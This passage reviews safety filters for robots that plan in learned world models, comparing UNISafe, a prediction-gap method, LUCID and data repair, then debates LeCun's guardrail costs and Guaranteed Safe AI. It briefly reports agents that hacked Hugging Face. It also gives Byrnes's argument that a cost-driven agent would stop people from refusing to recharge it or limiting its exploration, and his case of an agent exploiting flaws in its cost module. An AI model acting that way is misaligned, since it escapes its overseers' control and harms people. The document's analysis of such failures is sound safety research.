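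ACoFi's signal, the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds its training target, failed to rise for a different reason. It was zero for several steps in the slippery zone because the target was at least as high as the estimate. The target depends on the same critic, which had learned from rollouts at normal speed and rated the new position as safe. The signal therefore measured the critic's consistency with its own estimates. The distance between prediction and image rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

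### A vase and a tomato

In a simulated test, a Franka arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 1,286 failed and 1,714 safe recordings. Cao and Bansal first tested the filters with the model's natural errors. Their own filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. They then introduced larger errors by running the model at half or twice its normal time step, or by feeding it images that were two or four steps old.

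Under these conditions, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the plain filter and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the scene as unfamiliar and the safety policy kept pulling the arm back. The new filter also left more tasks unfinished than before, because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

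The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed throws. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful motions in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed motions that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| As in training | Many, with all four filters |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with UNISafe and the new filter, few with the plain filter and ACoFi |
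| Images ten steps old | Many with the new filter, at most half as many with any other |

The forceful throw was an unfamiliar action, so the ensemble's predictions disagreed and UNISafe intervened. Disagreement stayed low when the images were two-thirds of a second out of date, because the old images still looked familiar. UNISafe's tendency to stall also doesn't show up in replays, because a replay continues whatever the filter does.

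Searching for the lowest value raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits into the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second. Harmless surprises also widen the radius. For example, the error jumped when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that it reacts only after a prediction has proved wrong. In the bag example, the first mismatch would appear when the model had predicted a slow lift but the camera showed the bag tipping, one step after the last chance to prevent the spill. The car on the slippery floor avoided the obstacle because the error appeared several steps before the car reached it. The method therefore suits persistent errors, such as those caused by a slippery floor or a slow camera, but does little against a single wrong prediction at the last step at which failure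 can be prevented.

### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

A third remedy addresses outcomes that the model assigns some probability to but the filter loses by averaging, as in the earlier example of a lift with a 10% chance of a spill. Taking the worst of several random samples only partly solves this, because ten samples would include the spill only about 65% of the time.

Seo and Bajcsy therefore train the safety policy against an adversary. In their method, LUCID, a second network shifts the world model's predictions to lower the safety value, and the policy learns to stay safe despite these shifts. The shifted prediction must stay close to the original one, and the states it leads to must resemble recorded ones. LUCID sets both limits using held-out recordings.

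LUCID was tested on a simulated arm that tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness varied, and the robot didn't know them. The results below use a Dreamer agent as the task policy, with 2,000 runs per filter.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Plain latent filter | 45% | 54% | 1% |
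| Worst of several samples | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| LUCID without the familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 57% |

Without the familiarity limit, the adversary could make blocks fall in impossible ways, so every action looked dangerous. When the block's properties were fixed, this version had no failures and no successes. The first limit, on the permitted shift, also matters. On a simulated car pushed by random forces, halving that limit raised the share of unsafe states judged safe from 7% to 27%, and doubling it raised the share of safe states judged unsafe from 2% to 73%.

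When the properties were fixed, the proper version of LUCID still cut failures to 18%, from 39% with the plain filter. The remaining uncertainty came from the camera images and the model itself, so the method also covers some modelling errors. But Seo and Bajcsy point out that it helps only if the real outcome lies within the adversary's limits. If a car moves 1.5 times as fast as in any recording, the outcome may well lie outside them.

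UNISafe counts an unfamiliar transition as a failure, while LUCID prevents its adversary from using unfamiliar states, so those states don't count against an action. A builder could combine the two methods by first rejecting unfamiliar transitions and then planning for the worst outcome among the rest.

### Predicting and repairing the errors

The remedies above leave the world model as it is. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trace most of world models' errors to gaps in the training data and try to fill those gaps. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 427 hours of simulated control tasks and found three kinds of error, each of which would affect a safety filter differently.

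- The encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. For example, it may reconstruct a new maze with the walls of an old one. A filter would then protect the robot from the wrong walls.
- The predictions hardly depend on the action. All actions would then get nearly the same safety value, and the filter couldn't tell a gentle lift from a rough one.
- The predicted scene departs from physics, as when a ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point. The car that jumped out of the rectangle is an error of this kind.

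They also tested three warning signals that need no labels and no extra training. The first decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction still changes during the last stages of its computation, and the third compares predictions that start from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the error in the predicted images.

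Any of these signals could replace ensemble disagreement in UNISafe's margin, but they would be less useful there than the correlation suggests. The correlation pools 200 tasks, so part of it may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks, whereas a filter has to tell good moments from bad ones within a single task. Image error also averages over all pixels, so a few spilled sweets barely change it.

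To repair the model, Hansen and Wang used one of the signals to choose actions whose outcomes the model predicted badly, then trained it on what happened. With 50 such trajectories for each of ten new tasks, the average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. With trajectories from experts or human players, the score was 0.362. This is an efficient way to collect data in a simulator, but a real robot that sought out poorly predicted situations would risk unfamiliar accidents, so it would need a safety filter when the filter is least reliable. The researchers note that they haven't tested their findings on larger models or real robots.

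*MEND* (2026) proposes a method that finds the patches of a predicted latent state that look wrong during operation, and either moves them towards valid values or records them for later training. Correcting patches is risky for a safety filter because a patch showing a rare accident may also look wrong, and the method might move it back to something ordinary. This is the drift that Berger and colleagues warn about.

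### Which remedy catches which error

The unfinished tasks in this table come from different experiments, so they indicate a tendency and not a ranking.

| Remedy | Catches | Misses | Reacts | Unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Actions and situations missing from the recordings | Familiar-looking situations in which the world behaves differently | Before the action | From 1% to 8%, and up to 31% with a weaker policy |
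| Prediction gap (Cao and Bansal) | Lasting errors of any origin that show in the latent state | The first wrong prediction | At least one step after the error | More than with the plain filter, fewer than with UNISafe |
| LUCID | Bad outcomes that the model considers possible | Outcomes outside the calibrated limits | Before the action | From 2% to 8% |
| New data (Hansen and Wang) | Gaps that someone has found | Gaps that nobody has found | After retraining | Not measured |

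The choice of method depends on which error is most likely. In a home, where people give the robot objects it has never handled, UNISafe's caution is worthwhile even if some tasks go unfinished, as long as the robot can stop safely and ask for help. In a warehouse with fixed tasks, worn wheels and slow cameras are more likely than new objects, and the prediction gap would reveal them. LUCID suits tasks in which the same motion can succeed or fail, like sliding an egg onto a plate.

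The prediction gap is also the easiest to add to an existing filter, because it requires only a record of errors and a search, with no retraining. UNISafe and LUCID both require a new value function. Even without the search, a builder can log the gap and have the robot slow down when it grows.

None of these filters can correct for information the encoder discards. If a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, as Mootz and colleagues describe, the ensemble's members may agree and the prediction may match the next image exactly until an accident happens.

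## Proposals to use world-model constraints as guardrails for general AI agents

A latent safety filter protects a robot from a few known accidents. Some researchers want to use the same idea to stop much more general AI agents from causing harm. Such an agent would plan in a world model, and constraints on the predicted states would rule out harmful plans. Nobody would have to put the constraints into words, so the agent's safety wouldn't depend on how it interprets a written rule. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, has argued for this design since 2022.

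### LeCun's costs and guardrails

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes an agent that searches for actions whose predicted results have a low cost. Its cost module consists of an intrinsic cost, a fixed function that gives each state a single number for the agent's "discomfort", and a trainable critic that estimates future costs. These resemble the margin function and the safety value function with the sign reversed, but LeCun's agent minimises its cost over the long run, whereas a safety value depends only on the worst moment.

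For a robot, the intrinsic cost would rise with overloaded joints, extreme heat or a low battery, and fall when the robot was among people or saw them happy. LeCun wants this function to be immutable, so that the agent can't change it and drift towards bad behaviour.

In his slides, LeCun (2023) calls the safety terms guardrail objectives. The lecture slides by LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, attach guardrail costs to the predicted states along a plan and a task cost to the final state. Written as a sum, the agent's problem is

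$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ C_{\text{task}}(\hat z_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(\hat z_t).$$

An agent that minimizes the sum of task cost and guardrail cost can trade safety for progress on its task. Suppose a careful plan has a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0, while a reckless plan has a task cost of 0 and a guardrail cost of 2. The agent would choose the reckless plan, because its total is 2 rather than 3. With a hard constraint that rejects any plan with a positive guardrail cost, it would choose the careful one. The slides use both "costs" and "constraints", and AMI Labs describes planning "subject to safety guardrails", which suggests a hard constraint.

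LeCun claims that this design makes agents safe by construction. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts it with language models, whose safety comes from fine-tuning. The argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) is that fine-tuning covers common questions but always misses many rare ones, while a planner applies its guardrails to every plan, however unusual the situation. Brown University (2026) reports LeCun's warning that agents may be dangerous if they can't predict what their actions will do.

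But applying a guardrail to every plan helps only if the guardrail detects the harm. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun discussed OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed badly designed sandboxes and said the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do. A guardrail cost would have had to penalise breaking into another company's systems, which the request had not ruled out. The 2026 slides don't give a formula for any guardrail cost.

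One proposal is to plan at several levels, which allows planning further ahead than the few seconds of an imagined rollout. For example, to get a traveller from a New York office to Paris, a high-level model plans the trip to the airport, and lower levels plan how to get to the street and find a taxi. Each level has its own guardrails. High-level states contain fewer details, which makes long-range prediction easier, but a guardrail can only use the details that remain. A high-level guardrail might miss that the taxi hit a cyclist, for example, if the state only shows that the traveller is at the airport.

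LeCun's approach to uncertainty also conflicts with that of a safety filter. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that an agent unsure of an action's outcome should try the action and correct its model. The filter UNISafe treats the same uncertainty as a failure and blocks the action. An agent that learns by experiment therefore needs another rule to determine which experiments are safe.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

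Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want evidence that the constraints will hold. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what the model is unsure about
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
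- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't

The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A latent safety filter's world model is at level 1 because it is a trained black-box simulator. The filter's specification, that the margin must never fall below zero, is a logical rule containing a learned concept, which roughly matches level 4 out of 7. Verifiers are graded up to level 10, and strong guarantees require level 8 or above. Conformal calibration doesn't fit the verifier scale neatly, because it bounds an error rate but proves nothing about unfamiliar situations.

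A proof in the world model says nothing about the model's own mistakes, so Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 97.5% for 25 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps, which a robot arm acting 15 times a second completes in just over a minute. A 99% guarantee over an eight-hour day would require an error rate of about one in 43 million steps. The paper therefore suggests approving a system for a limited time and checking it again before it continues. It also calls for a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, and for a trustworthy backup system, since switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe.

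Since 2024, researchers have verified small systems of this kind. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the partly verified image-based car described earlier. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a symbolic, checkable version of their world model while they learn. It cites methods that measure the error of such a symbolic version and guarantee that a policy update is safe.

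Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* proposes using a separate AI with no goals of its own as the guardrail. This AI estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and rejects the action if harm is likely. It works like a switching filter without a safety policy, but it reasons about statements, so its constraints depend on language.

### Byrnes on the choice of costs

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that nobody knows which costs would make LeCun's agent safe. He starts with the drives LeCun suggests. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure that people can't refuse to recharge it. A curious agent has a reason to stop people from limiting what it explores. Removing curiosity may not be an option, because the agent may need it to learn.

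LeCun's paper describes the kinder drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes suggests a way to build them. People would watch video from the robot and score each frame for whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the scores, and the developers would then freeze it inside the cost module. Engineers build a margin function in almost the same way.

Byrnes then imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin. They are euphoric and constantly thank the agent, so the network may give the scene an excellent score. The network has to score scenes far from anything people labelled, and the critic has to evaluate plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent's search makes both problems worse because it favours plans that exploit errors in the network and the critic.

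One commenter replied that LeCun's cost module receives latent states, not video. Byrnes accepts that this might make the first problem less severe, but thinks it could make labelling much harder, because people would have to judge how the agent represents a scene as well as the scene itself. He also asks how a fixed cost function can work when the latent states keep changing as the world model learns. Latent safety filters avoid this by freezing the world model, but LeCun wants agents that adapt quickly. Another commenter suggested limiting the highest levels of the world model to very small changes over any five-year period, which would make the agent much less adaptable.

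Dalrymple and colleagues offer a better reply by requiring a specification that the agent can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by optimizing further. The heroin example is a stronger objection to an objective that rewards ever more happiness than to a constraint that only excludes injury. But the agent must still search for a way to do its task, and that search may find a harmful plan that the constraint fails to exclude.

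Another option is to penalise unfamiliar plans, as UNISafe does. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to stop an agent from learning new things or doing research. Even when the tasks only involve moving blocks, UNISafe leaves more of them unfinished than a plain filter does.

LeCun regards AI safety as ordinary engineering. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compares it to making aircraft safe through careful design and regulation. Byrnes allows that the problem may be soluble, since human kindness must have some mechanism. He disagrees with LeCun largely because he thinks developers may build a capable agent before they find the right cost functions.

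### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can prove much about physical harm in the near future. He uses the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

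Living things are much harder to model. Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. He expects guarantees to cover rough approximations over short periods at best, which is consistent with the results for latent safety filters.

A commenter objected that Dickson attacks a stronger proposal than the one its supporters made. The commenter argued that engineers could build a DNA synthesiser that can't produce certain known pathogens by using a list of sequences, without simulating a human body. This is a fair reply for that narrow case, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose bounding the risk of harmful applications for any given sequence, which would require far more knowledge of biology.

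Steve Omohundro, another of their co-authors, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that AI would soon do much of the proving. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, and LeCun lists theorem proving among their abilities in his slides. Better provers make verification easier, but they don't show that the world model is accurate.

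They also do not supply the specification. In the same discussion, a commenter imagined a program whose normal requests trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. To prove the program harmless, its developers would have to describe every way it could damage the rest of the world. Asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, Omohundro said his focus was on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. That goal is more achievable, but it leaves the agent's other actions unchecked.

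Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part design doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on studying specific threats. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This defence works for equations that an engineer can read, but it is much weaker for a latent state of 512 numbers, because nobody can inspect the assumptions in it.

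They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. But an agent can pursue its goal well without modelling the damage it does along the way. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, for example, the unfiltered planner reached most of its goals despite frequent collisions.

### Harms that are hard to label

A constraint can be learned only if people can recognise the hazard and the recordings include it. Many of the harms people worry about with general agents don't meet these conditions.

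Social harms often depend on context that the agent's sensors don't capture. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. The image is the same either way, so a label based on the image alone can't be right in both cases. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A drone can respect the strictest of several people's limits, but an agent that avoided everything anyone considered harmful might be unable to do anything.

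When harm is delayed, the labeller has no frame to mark as a failure. If a chatbot gives bad financial advice, the loss may appear years later and have several causes. The recording would have to continue until the loss appeared, and the world model would have to predict it when the chatbot gave the advice. LeCun's high-level models might predict that far ahead, but they would need to retain whatever detail made the advice bad.

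There are no examples of failure for a harm that has never happened. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative rules that exclude more than necessary, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule needs no examples of disaster, but it would also prevent an agent from doing most useful work. They also expect better AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications conflict. People would still have to decide which one was right. Bengio's guardrail could in principle recognise a new kind of harm by reasoning about it, but the results would depend on how it interprets "harm".

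### From a robot arm to a general agent

| Requirement | Latent safety filter | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | One that people can label, such as a spill | All serious harms, including disputed, delayed and new ones |
| Fallback | A trained safety policy, or stopping | A safe response in every situation |
| Horizon | Usually seconds | Possibly months or years |
| Setting | One robot and familiar objects | Many environments, with people and other software |
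| World model | Frozen before the filter's training | Learns during use |

Predicting over a long horizon is mainly a problem of scale. LeCun proposes to extend the horizon with higher-level models, and Dalrymple and colleagues propose to divide it into shorter approved periods. The formula above gives the accuracy the model would need, but it doesn't rule out reaching it.

Dickson also describes the difficulty of modelling complex settings as a limit of current science. Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic, and suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and checking the plan against each. This resembles LUCID's planning for the worst plausible outcome and has the same drawback, which is that fewer plans pass as the set grows.

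Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a backup "appropriate for its domain of use", which assumes that the designers know the domain. A car can brake, and a robot arm can often put down what it is holding. But an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system may have no safe place to stop. Designers could prepare a fallback for each such task only if they foresaw the tasks.

*Latent Safety Filters* proves that missing information can be a problem in principle for certain encoders, but a different encoder or another sensor may solve it.

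The researchers disagree most about how hard it is to specify harm. LeCun treats it as an engineering problem, while Dalrymple and colleagues consider it difficult but expect AI to make it easier. Byrnes calls it an open problem that may have no solution. The commenter with the database example has heard of no verification method that could handle unknown side effects. Making the world model larger won't solve this by itself, because the model predicts what will happen, not whether it is acceptable. In Byrnes's example, a larger model would predict the patients' gratitude more accurately, but the cost module would still count it as a success.
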